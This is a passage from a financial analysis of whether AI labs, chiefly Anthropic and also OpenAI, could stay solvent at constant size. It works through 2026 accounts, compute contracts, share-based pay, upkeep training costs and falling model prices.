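A model trained this year may earn most of its revenue next year, which is a reasonable argument against charging its full training cost this year. Suppose the invented lab instead splits each year's training cost equally between that year and the next. It spent 15 on training last year and 35 this year, so this year's charge is half of each, or 25 in total. Its accounting profit becomes 45 − 25 = 20, up from 10.

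The owners' capital also rises, because the half of last year's training cost that the lab had not yet charged, 7.5, now counts as an asset. Capital at the start of the year was therefore 157.5, and the required return is 18.9. Economic profit is +1.1 instead of −8, so the lab now earns more than its owners require, even though its customers, models and cash are unchanged.

Now suppose the lab stops expanding next year and pays only for upkeep of 20.

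| Year | Spent on training | Profit if charged at once | Profit if spread over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year, still expanding | 35 | 10 | 20 |
| First year at constant size | 20 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Second year at constant size | 20 | 25 | 25 |

When the lab stops expanding, its profit rises immediately if it charges training at once, but falls in the first year if it spreads the cost, because it is still charging half of the previous year's larger budget. Someone who looked only at the spread figures might conclude that stopping had hurt the lab, even though it had 15 more in cash than the year before. From the second year on, the two methods give the same profit as long as the training budget stays constant.

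Spreading the cost also makes rising upkeep look less dangerous. In the example where *U* grows by 30% a year, the lab is 12.1 short of cash in the fifth year, but its accounts would show a loss of only 5.5 if it spread the cost. The cash cost of upkeep is safer to use in the formula when judging whether a lab can survive. Spread costs are more useful for judging whether its models earn back what the owners invested in them.

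The way a lab obtains computing capacity can affect its reported profit, even if its training policy stays the same. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud computing, which it recorded as an expense when the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and it spreads those costs over time. Someone comparing its profits before and after the shift could mistake a change in accounting for a change in the business.

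### Pay in shares and the life of a model

Companies often publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out share-based pay. Tully, for example, reports an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but with all costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss in that period. Leaving out share-based pay is fair if the only question is whether the lab can pay next month's bills, because that pay uses no cash.

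A profit figure that leaves out share pay is a poor guide to profit at constant size. Suppose the invented lab's running costs of 55 leave out 12 of share pay, so that its full running costs are 67 and *m* is 0.33. With *U* at 20, *P* drops from 25 to 13, and with *U* at 35 it drops from 10 to −2. Employees may accept shares because they expect the lab to grow and the shares to rise in value. If the lab stopped growing, they might well ask for cash instead, so a lab of constant size should probably count share pay as a full cost. A falling share price could also lead employees to ask for cash, which could damage even a lab that doesn't need new investors.

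The most uncertain figure may be how long a model stays useful. If a lab needs a new model every *L* years to keep its customers, and each one costs *C*, then upkeep, *U*, is roughly *C*/*L* a year. With *C* at 40, a model that lasts two years means upkeep of 20 and a *P* of 25. If it lasts one year, upkeep is 40 and *P* is 5. If it lasts nine months, upkeep is about 53 and the lab loses about 8 a year. The lab breaks even at a little under eleven months, so a lab that was profitable without growing could start losing money if a rival releases a better model a few months early.

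## Applying the calculation to Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later, so *P* = *mR* − *U* can now be calculated with real numbers. A net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 drew the most attention, but almost none of that loss is relevant to whether Anthropic could survive without growing.

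### From $16.3 billion of revenue to an $80.7 billion loss

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, lists the company's largest operating costs, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the figures from the operating loss to the net loss. The table combines their figures. The two lines marked with an asterisk are the amounts needed to make the totals agree.

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
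|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −8.9 |
| Personnel | −3.2 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | −3.2 |
| Other operating costs* | −1.7 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.4 |
| Revaluation of note purchase agreements | −8.8 |
| Interest and other items* | +1.1 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

Most of the net loss comes from the rising value of the convertible notes. If a note that cost $100 now converts into shares worth $300, the company records a loss of $200, although it pays nobody. The charge reflects a real cost to the earlier shareholders, who will own a smaller part of a more valuable company, but it doesn't make Anthropic more likely to miss a payment. Mowshowitz regards these notes as already converted in practice. If so, such charges should soon stop.

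Without either revaluation, Anthropic would have made a net profit of about $0.4 billion, because its other income, probably mostly interest on its cash, was larger than its operating loss. Parekh also cites a calculation by the news site The Information that removes only the $72.4 billion and gives a loss of about $8.4 billion. Most of that loss still comes from the other revaluation, so it is a poor measure of how much the business itself lost.

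### What the smaller figures measure

The operating loss of $693 million is the best starting point for the calculation because it includes the full cost of research and share-based pay. But it combines a loss of about $1.67 billion in the first quarter with a profit of $974 million in the second, Anthropic's only profitable quarter of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The total also doesn't separate research that kept old customers from research that won new ones.

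The adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion leaves out share-based pay and non-cash donations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports share-based pay of $2.2 billion for a company of about 5,300 people. That is roughly $415,000 per employee in six months. Paying employees the same value in cash would have turned the adjusted profit into a loss of about $0.6 billion, so the adjusted figure is a poor guide to profit at constant size.

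Operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash, which is $4.6 billion better than the operating loss. Share-based pay and donations account for about half of the gap. According to Franzen, Anthropic attributes the improvement in its cash flow partly to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. A company gains from this kind of timing only once and may lose the gain in the next period, so doubling the $3.9 billion would be a poor estimate of a year's cash flow.

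Capital spending was $482 million, which left about $3.45 billion of free cash flow, meaning cash from operations after paying for equipment and other long-lived assets. Capital spending was small because Anthropic has mostly rented its computers, and rent counts as an operating cost. Capital spending is a fair measure of how much a manufacturer invests in growth, but most of Anthropic's investment in growth is in the $8.9 billion for compute. The measure may soon become more informative, since Anthropic has begun to buy chips and equip some data centres itself.

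### Cheaper compute per dollar of revenue, and a dearer third quarter

Parekh reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $2.51 for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. In the year to that quarter, its revenue grew by 1,368% and its compute costs by 300%.

The ratio includes compute for research and training, which doesn't rise automatically with each new customer, so its fall doesn't show that Claude became five times cheaper to run. Suppose that for each dollar of revenue, a lab spends $2 on compute for research and 50 cents on compute for serving customers. If revenue grows tenfold and research spending only doubles, total compute per dollar of revenue falls from $2.50 to $0.90, even though serving still costs 50 cents. Some of Anthropic's improvement must have come from spreading research over more revenue. This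 advantage of size supports the argument that a small lab would struggle to pay for frontier research, but it doesn't show that a lab with $46 billion of revenue a year, four times Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, has to keep growing.

The trend reversed in the third quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile written for investors, gives compute costs of $9.9 billion on revenue of $17.0 billion, or $0.58 per dollar of revenue. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter, and compute costs rose by $4.3 billion. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute costs on short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year ones.

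Expensive compute reduced Anthropic's profit but would not alone have caused its operating loss of $567 million. Rijo reports from the amended filing that Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, more than in the second quarter, even though compute took a larger share of revenue.

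This also explains how a quarter with an operating loss could have a positive adjusted margin. Before the amended filing, Bloomberg reported an adjusted margin of 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion, a figure that Mowshowitz repeats. That implies an adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion. According to Nolan, the final margin was 15%, or about $2.5 billion. The slightly higher revenue explains less than a quarter of the difference, so Anthropic must also have lowered its adjusted costs or excluded more of them.

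Subtracting $2.0 billion for donations and about $1.1 billion for share-based pay from Anthropic's adjusted profit of $2.5 billion gives a loss of about $0.6 billion. The $1.1 billion is inferred from the other numbers, but it fits the $2.2 billion that Anthropic recorded for the previous two quarters together. Anyone who compares the $567 million loss with OpenAI's operating loss needs to know what OpenAI's figure includes. If it leaves out share-based pay, the matching figure for Anthropic is the adjusted profit of $2.5 billion.

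### Profit at constant size

The published cost categories show what Anthropic bought, such as compute or staff time, but not how it used them, so its research spending has to be estimated. Downing reports that less than a third of first-half compute went on serving customers, which implies that about $6.0 billion or more went on other things, mainly research and training. If research spending was $6.0 billion, running costs were about $11.0 billion, and *m*, the share of revenue left after running costs, was about 0.32.

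If 75% of the research was upkeep, *U* was $4.5 billion and *P* was 0.32 × 16.3 − 4.5, or about $0.8 billion for the half-year. The table repeats the calculation for other upkeep shares and periods, with two thirds of compute assumed to go to research in every quarter.

| Profit at constant size, $ billion | Upkeep 50% of research | Upkeep 75% | Upkeep 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 2.3 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
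| Second quarter | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Third quarter without the donation charges | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The right-hand column equals the operating result, because a lab whose research is all upkeep would save nothing by giving up expansion. Anthropic would have broken even with upkeep at about 88% of research in the first half and 91% in the third quarter. So if at least about a tenth of its research was for expansion, it could have covered its costs at its existing size.

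This estimate is rough, and the true profit could be higher or lower. The calculation understates what Anthropic would save by dropping expansion, because it leaves out researchers' pay and keeps all $3.2 billion of spending on sales, marketing and partnerships, some of which went to finding new customers. But research's share of compute may have fallen in the third quarter if Anthropic rented the extra computers mainly to serve users. If research used half of compute instead of two thirds, the third-quarter profit at 75% upkeep would drop from $1.1 billion to $0.7 billion.

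Falling prices are a more serious problem. Anthropic estimates that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3% to 5%, depending on which quarter's revenue is used as the base. If cuts of this size happened every quarter, a lab with constant usage would lose 13% to 19% of its revenue a year. On third-quarter figures, even the lower rate would cost about $9 billion a year, twice the profit at 75% upkeep. However, Anthropic introduced some of these price cuts with new versions of its models, and if those versions are also cheaper to run, lower costs would offset part of the loss.

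Upkeep may also become more expensive. Suppose all of Anthropic's research is upkeep, revenue stays at the third-quarter level, and upkeep rises by 30% a year. The loss would be about $2 billion in the first year and more than $50 billion in the fifth. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would run out in the sixth year. If upkeep tripled every year instead, they would run out in the third. These estimates leave out the compute contracts, which could use up the reserve much sooner.

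On the first of the four tests, Anthropic would probably not have lost money in mid-2026 if it had stayed the same size, before counting those contracts. Whether the profit would have lasted is much less certain. That depends mostly on how quickly upkeep rises, which can't be determined from the accounts.

Its investors would still have been badly disappointed. At 50% upkeep, the third-quarter profit comes to about $11 billion a year. Investors who want a 12% return would pay about $91 billion for that, and the cash and short-term investments would add another $132 billion. The total is less than a quarter of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026, so they were paying mostly for growth. This gives shareholders a very strong reason to want expansion, but it is a growth drive rather than a need to grow, because a company can lose three quarters of its market value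 and still pay its bills.

### Where the money for growth came from

Anthropic has no retained earnings to reinvest, so it doesn't fit the usual picture of a firm under pressure to grow, in which an owner makes a profit and has to put it back into the business. It lost $42.0 billion in 2025, and Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. These losses total $146 billion over 21 months and leave Anthropic with an accumulated deficit, which the $974 million it made from operations in the second quarter did not eliminate.

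Even if the $146 billion deficit is mostly an accounting effect of revaluation, cash figures lead to the same conclusion. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still had $131.7 billion. Its business had therefore used up about $9.4 billion more than it had brought in since the company began, even after the good first half of 2026. Mowshowitz reasonably takes this as a sign of how little Anthropic has spent, but it also means that the business had not yet produced an overall surplus.

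That calculation depends on how much cash Anthropic had. Tully reports $122 billion of cash and short-term investments, while other accounts of the prospectus report $131.7 billion for the same date. The higher figure is more reliable. Rijo divides it into $112.4 billion of cash and $19.3 billion of short-term investments, and Parekh reports the same total. Tully gives no breakdown, and neither of Rijo's components matches $122 billion. By the end of September the total had risen only slightly, to $131.9 billion. The $146.6 billion of "liquidity" that Anthropic reported for that date also includes $14.8 billion it could borrow under a credit line.

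In the first half of 2026, Anthropic raised $110.8 billion from financing and generated $3.9 billion from operations, so about 97% of the new money came from outside the company. At its first-half rate of free cash flow, Anthropic would have needed about 16 years to save $110.8 billion.

Customers, rather than investors, paid for most of the research Anthropic did in those six months, with some help from employees who accepted shares and from the timing of payments. The $3.9 billion is what was left after Anthropic had paid for its computers, including those it used for research, and most of the investors' money was still in the bank at the end of June. Outside capital paid for the shortfall of earlier years and now supports the coming expansion. Suppliers would hardly have promised Anthropic hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing if it had only a few billion of its own to pay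 them with.

Growth on the scale that Anthropic plans therefore depends on outside capital rather than reinvested profit. Competition can't be forcing the company to reinvest profits it has never accumulated, but it could still force Anthropic to keep spending more of its revenue on upkeep. Investors could also make growth a condition of money that Anthropic can't do without. In mid-2026 Anthropic had far more money than its existing business needed, and it would need more from investors mainly to pay for capacity it had ordered for growth.

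## Working out how much revenue the compute contracts require

The estimate that Anthropic could have covered its costs at constant size left out its compute contracts, and a contract can create a need to grow where there was none. The invented lab with revenue of 100 and upkeep of 20 earns 25 a year if it stays the same size. Suppose it expects many new customers and orders extra capacity for 40 a year, to start in two years and run for five. If the customers don't come, the lab loses 15 a year until the contract ends. It therefore needs either a reserve of 75 to cover the losses or revenue of about 115 to avoid them. An extra 15 in revenue is enough because the lab would already be paying for the computers that serve the extra customers.

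Such a contract requires the lab to reach a certain size, but not to keep growing after that unless the lab signs another one.

Customers rarely make commitments that match a developer's compute contracts. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. At the end of June, customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, and Anthropic's own non-cancellable purchases are about 41 times that amount.

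### Amodei on misjudging growth by a year

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the danger in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Fortune (2026) reported in February. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so Amodei had to decide then how much compute to buy for 2027. If tenfold growth continued, annualized revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion of compute a year to match.

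Amodei said "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue came to only $800 billion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill. If the last tenfold increase came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion.

The trillion-dollar order is dangerous because the bill equals all of the forecast revenue. In a toy model from the same interview, a lab pays $100 billion for compute, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and trains models on the other half. Leaving other costs aside, the lab makes a $50 billion profit. Its revenue could fall a third short of the forecast before it lost money, and its researchers could use the computers that customers didn't need. The risk of bankruptcy therefore depends on how large an order the lab chooses to place relative to its forecast.

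Patel objected that buying $1 trillion of compute is worthwhile if a competitor is buying that much. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Ordering too little compute is also risky. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that a shortage of capacity could send customers to competitors. He also said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. If a shortage could put a lab out of business, competition would be forcing it to sign compute contracts, and would therefore be the underlying source of the pressure those contracts create.

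The third quarter of 2026 is some evidence against this. Anthropic had ordered too little compute and had to rent more at expensive short-term rates, yet its revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter. The mistake cost it money but didn't drive away large numbers of customers. The outcome might have been much worse if nobody had had spare compute to rent.

Anthropic's need to grow, if it has one, is also recent. It signed its large contracts with Google and Amazon in March and April 2026, after the interview. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush to sign deals to demand for Claude that surprised the company.

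### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they cover different contracts and dates. Tully counts $630 billion across seven deals for computing services and equipment in the October prospectus. Parekh counts about $800 billion from the same document. Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November.

The newest figure is the best measure of everything Anthropic has signed, but Anthropic might not have to pay all of it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports that it includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that hadn't started by the end of September. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord getting finance or permits. The bill could also be higher, because Anthropic has agreed to buy more capacity on Google's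 chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic leaves this purchase out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on what its suppliers deliver.

AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, which agrees with Tully's 70% of $630 billion. The largest part is $276.2 billion of minimum spending with three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) breaks this down into $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Most of the remaining $165.5 billion is probably the $161 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom.

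Anthropic can still end any of the three "non-cancellable" cloud contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, and it can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

The contracts with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are much less binding. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on them into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

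### The revenue Anthropic needs

A lab can meet its contracts in a given year if

revenue + usable cash + new finance ≥ contracted compute + all other costs.

Anthropic has published enough of its payment schedule to estimate its annual compute bill. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. The remaining $449 billion falls due from 2031 to 2045, averaging about $30 billion a year.

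Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year. At the third-quarter rate, costs other than compute were about $23 billion a year. That figure excludes the non-cash donation charges and counts share-based pay as if it were paid in cash. The table assumes that revenue and these other costs stay flat and that Anthropic buys no compute beyond what it has already ordered. It excludes interest and tax.

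| $ billion a year | Contracted compute | Compute plus other costs | Gap at constant revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full total, October 2026 to September 2027 | 71 | 94 | 26 |
| Full total, October 2027 to December 2030 | 117 | 140 | 72 |
| Full total, 2031 to 2045 | 30 | 53 | none |
| Non-cancellable part, spread evenly over five years | 88 | 111 | 44 |
| Non-cancellable part, spread evenly over seven years | 63 | 86 | 18 |

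To pay the full bill from revenue alone in the later 2020s, Anthropic would need about $140 billion a year, slightly more than twice its third-quarter rate. But it also held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share offering in November raised $81 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. Some of the $81 billion went to earlier shareholders who sold their own shares. Anthropic was selling 97% of the shares on offer, under the terms in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If that proportion held, it received about $79 billion before fees, bringing its reserve to about $211 billion.

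Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* that the offering raised more than $100 billion. That figure probably includes a separate $26 billion placement of shares, which would make Anthropic's reserve even larger.

With the lower figure, the gaps through 2030 total $261 billion, about $50 billion more than the reserve. Anthropic could therefore pay its full bill on constant revenue until about the spring of 2030. To keep paying through the end of that year, it would need revenue of about $80 billion a year from the start, 17% more than its third-quarter rate.

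The non-cancellable part is easier to pay. It would use $128 billion of the reserve if spread over seven years, or about $218 billion if spread over five, in which case the reserve would run out shortly before the end. The seven-year figure is probably more accurate. Sean calculates that the three cloud minimums average about $34 billion a year over their terms, and that the five-year Broadcom leases would add about $32 billion a year once they had all started.

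Anthropic could also close the $50 billion shortfall by giving notice to SpaceXAI. Ending those contracts by July 2027 would save about $56 billion by the end of 2028, assuming the published schedule counts them in full. Anthropic would still have far more compute on order than it used in the third quarter, provided its other suppliers delivered on time.

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments. That is true if it wants to take all the capacity it has ordered and keep most of its reserve, but it overstates what the company needs to survive. Companies also have a legal reason to state risks as strongly as they can in a prospectus, since shareholders may sue over a danger they left out.

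The weakest assumption in this calculation is that revenue would hold steady. If revenue fell by a fifth and stayed there, the gap to the end of 2030 would grow by $58 billion. Falling prices make a drop in revenue more likely. If prices fell by 3% a quarter, Anthropic would have to sell about two thirds more usage by the end of 2030 to keep its revenue the same, although it would already have paid for much of the capacity needed.

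The capacity on order would also help with upkeep training. Anthropic's compute cost $39 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If two thirds of that went to research, and all the research was upkeep, the contracts would leave room for upkeep to grow by 30% a year until the end of 2030. If upkeep tripled every year instead, Anthropic would need more compute and more money within about a year and a half.

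### Finance that depends on growth

The calculation leaves out any new funding after the share offering. Anthropic has arranged several other sources of funding, but some would be hard to use if the company had stopped growing.

Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by December 2030. Zinner reports that access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and that Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses the targets. This makes the money least certain when revenue falls short. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each available once Anthropic's computing capacity under their agreements reaches a set level. Such conditions could compel a lab to grow if it needed the money to survive, but Anthropic doesn't seem to need it yet.

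Broadcom's financing doesn't have to wait for growth in the same way, but Anthropic has to repay it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay its chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% annual interest, added to the debt every quarter, or 13% if they are issued while Anthropic is in breach. At 9%, $10 billion of rent put off for five years becomes a debt of $15.6 billion. The notes could cover most of the $50 billion shortfall in 2030, but Anthropic would then need more revenue or another lender to repay them when they came due.

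### OpenAI's plans and contracts

OpenAI is private and has no public prospectus, so its plans are better known than its obligations. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The projection rose to $750 billion in July, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. In a presentation prepared that month for a computing deal, OpenAI put the cost of compute and infrastructure at $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The $856 billion figure may cover more kinds of spending than the $750 billion projection.

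These are forecasts of what OpenAI will spend. AIStockWire instead adds up signed contracts, and its total of $730.4 billion is close to the $750 billion forecast only by coincidence. The total includes optional capacity up to the maximum in each contract, and some of the contracts run beyond 2030. About $300 billion is for Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that Amazon's share is $138 billion over eight years.

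It is unclear how much of this spending is binding, because neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have disclosed whether OpenAI can cancel the three largest contracts, which total $688 billion. OpenAI can cancel part of the other $42.4 billion, which it has committed to two smaller suppliers, CoreWeave and Cerebras. It also hasn't published a timetable for its spending with Microsoft, so any estimate of the yearly bill depends on assumptions. If OpenAI paid the full $730.4 billion evenly, it would owe $146 billion a year over five years or $104 billion a year over seven. If only half were binding and OpenAI paid it evenly over seven years, it would still owe $52 billion a year.

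OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had been roughly flat for two months by the end of November. Actual revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, and the operating loss was $13.5 billion. Dina reports that this loss includes share-based pay, so it can be compared with Anthropic's $567 million.

A loss of that size suggests that OpenAI would lose money even if it stopped expanding. Its costs for the quarter were $23.5 billion, and it would have had to cut 57% of them to break even. OpenAI committed roughly $50 billion to compute for 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Cutting all of that would not have removed the loss, and OpenAI needs compute to run its products. Its spending sped up in the second half of the year, so its third-quarter compute may have cost more than the average. But even if that compute cost $20 billion,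 OpenAI would have had to cut two thirds of it to break even. It could also have saved on sales and hiring, though probably not enough to change the result.

OpenAI's plans for 2027 depend on very fast growth. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue of about $105 billion. The 2027 figures imply spending of about $145 billion. If OpenAI spent that much but revenue stayed at $50 billion, the gap would be $95 billion. With the same revenue but costs held at the third-quarter rate, the gap would be about $44 billion.

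Investors are unlikely to fill either gap easily. In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. It was still trying to close the round in early December. The $20 billion would cover the larger gap for two and a half months and the smaller one for about five. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

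OpenAI therefore looks much closer than Anthropic to having to grow. Its present revenue can't cover its planned spending, and may not cover its contracts. Whether it must grow depends on how much cash it holds and how far it can cut costs and get out of those contracts.

### Cancelling, delaying and reselling

OpenAI's changes of plan are some evidence that its spending is flexible. Stan notes that in February the company presented its $600 billion target as more moderate than earlier expectations. Five months later, the figure in its presentation was about 43% higher. A company that revises a five-year budget this much in a few months probably isn't bound by most of it. Announced deals can also shrink. The chipmaker Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but ended up with a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B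 to $30B* (2026).

But targets and letters of intent aren't contracts. In a crisis OpenAI would need suppliers to release it from signed agreements, which is harder to ask for. Oracle would have a strong reason to compromise, because OpenAI accounts for nearly half of the $638 billion that Oracle's customers have contracted to buy. But Oracle also has a strong reason not to wait long for its money. 鲍 and 张 report that it expects to spend about $70 billion on new capacity in its 2027 financial year and plans to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. Google and Amazon are better placed to be patient with Anthropic, because they have large other businesses and, as shareholders, would lose more than their contracts if it failed.

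Supplier delays help a lab that has ordered too much computing capacity by giving it more time to find customers or negotiate. Cloud companies generally earn their money as they deliver capacity, so a late data centre postpones the bill, but the lab still owes the money once the computers arrive. Much of OpenAI's capacity doesn't exist yet. Oracle is still developing most of the 6 gigawatts it has promised, and the first part of a site in Ohio that Nvidia is backing with up to $105 billion should open by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

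A lab with more computers than it needs can rent them out if its suppliers allow it. SpaceX has done this with computers it owns. According to its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX trained its Grok model at one data centre site while renting capacity at that site and another to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The two companies later enlarged the deal.

Anthropic wouldn't need a good price for the compute it resold. If it needed no more compute than in the third quarter of 2026, it would have about $78 billion of spare compute a year from October 2027, and reselling that at 20 cents on the dollar would raise about $50 billion by the end of 2030. But it couldn't use the resold capacity for upkeep, so reselling works best if upkeep rises slowly.

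The resale price would depend on why the lab had stopped growing. If it had lost customers to rivals, those rivals would probably want its computers. In September 2026 OpenAI still thought it had far too little compute, and Nvidia's chief executive had recently estimated that chip suppliers could meet only about 70% of demand. If demand for AI fell everywhere, every lab would have spare computers at once, and reselling them would bring in very little. Amodei's scenario, in which customers arrive a year or two later than the industry expected, is an example of the second case.

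### New shares or a new owner

A lab that loses money at constant size can sell new shares only if investors expect its losses to end. Anthropic's losses might end, because its contracted compute bill falls sharply after 2030. If it could then make a steady profit of $10 billion a year, investors who wanted a 12% return would value those profits at about $83 billion in 2031, or about $53 billion in 2027. That is only slightly more than the $50 billion Anthropic would be short, so investors would want nearly the whole company in exchange for covering the shortfall. Even if the sale saved the lab, existing shareholders would be left with very little of it.

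OpenAI would find this harder, because it has struggled to raise $20 billion even while forecasting that its revenue will triple, and investors would presumably offer less for a company that expected no growth. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion. A lower valuation alone wouldn't stop it from raising money, but at some point investors would doubt that any amount would be enough.

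The remaining option is to sell the whole company. The most likely buyers are large technology companies that already supply the labs and would value their models and staff. Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of its shares and Google to 14.99%, but each can waive its own limit. Regulators might object to either as a buyer. Any buyer would take on the compute contracts and have to pay for them from its other income if the lab's revenue didn't cover them. The lab could then survive without growing, though its founders would no longer decide how fast it moved.

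## Separating training that keeps customers from training that expands the business

Spending on upkeep training is the least certain number in any estimate of whether a lab could stay the same size. No lab publishes this figure, and the estimates for Anthropic assumed it was 50%, 75% or all of research spending. To see what upkeep has to achieve, suppose a lab keeps selling its current model but trains no successor.

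At first the lab would be very profitable. Without research compute costs, Anthropic would have made about $8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, leaving out the donation charges. That is revenue of $17.0 billion minus an estimated $3.3 billion for serving customers and $5.7 billion of other costs.

Then rivals would catch up. Once one of them offered an equally good model for less, the lab would have to cut its price or lose customers. Its revenue would fall either way, but it would still owe salaries, rent and any compute it couldn't cancel. Eventually the margin on its remaining sales would no longer cover those costs.

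### How fast an old model loses its price

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science test in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

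Prices for a given level of performance fell fastest when that level was new, by 66% a quarter. Two years later, they were falling by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it. A lab that stopped training just after a release would lose this premium almost immediately.

The 13-fold figure is only a rough guide to how a lab's revenue changes. Estimates vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on another. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors' money has let AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen faster than costs. Many customers also pay for the best model they can get rather than the cheapest one that passes a test.

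Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that free models threaten the leading labs less than it seems, because the labs' own models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is true of a lab that keeps training, but much of the saving comes from new models, as it did with Luna. A lab that trained no new models could still cut costs with better chips and serving software, but it would miss the savings that new models bring.

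List prices for the best models have fallen much more slowly. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, reports that OpenAI priced its November flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% below what it had charged for GPT-6 Astra two and a half months earlier. Anthropic made the same cut with Claude Fable 5.2. Buyers got a newer model as well as a lower price, so a lab with only the old model to sell would probably have to cut its price by more than 20%.

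The table shows how long Anthropic could have gone without a successor model before it made a loss, starting from its third-quarter figures. It assumes that the company could stop paying for research compute and that the cost of serving each customer stays the same.

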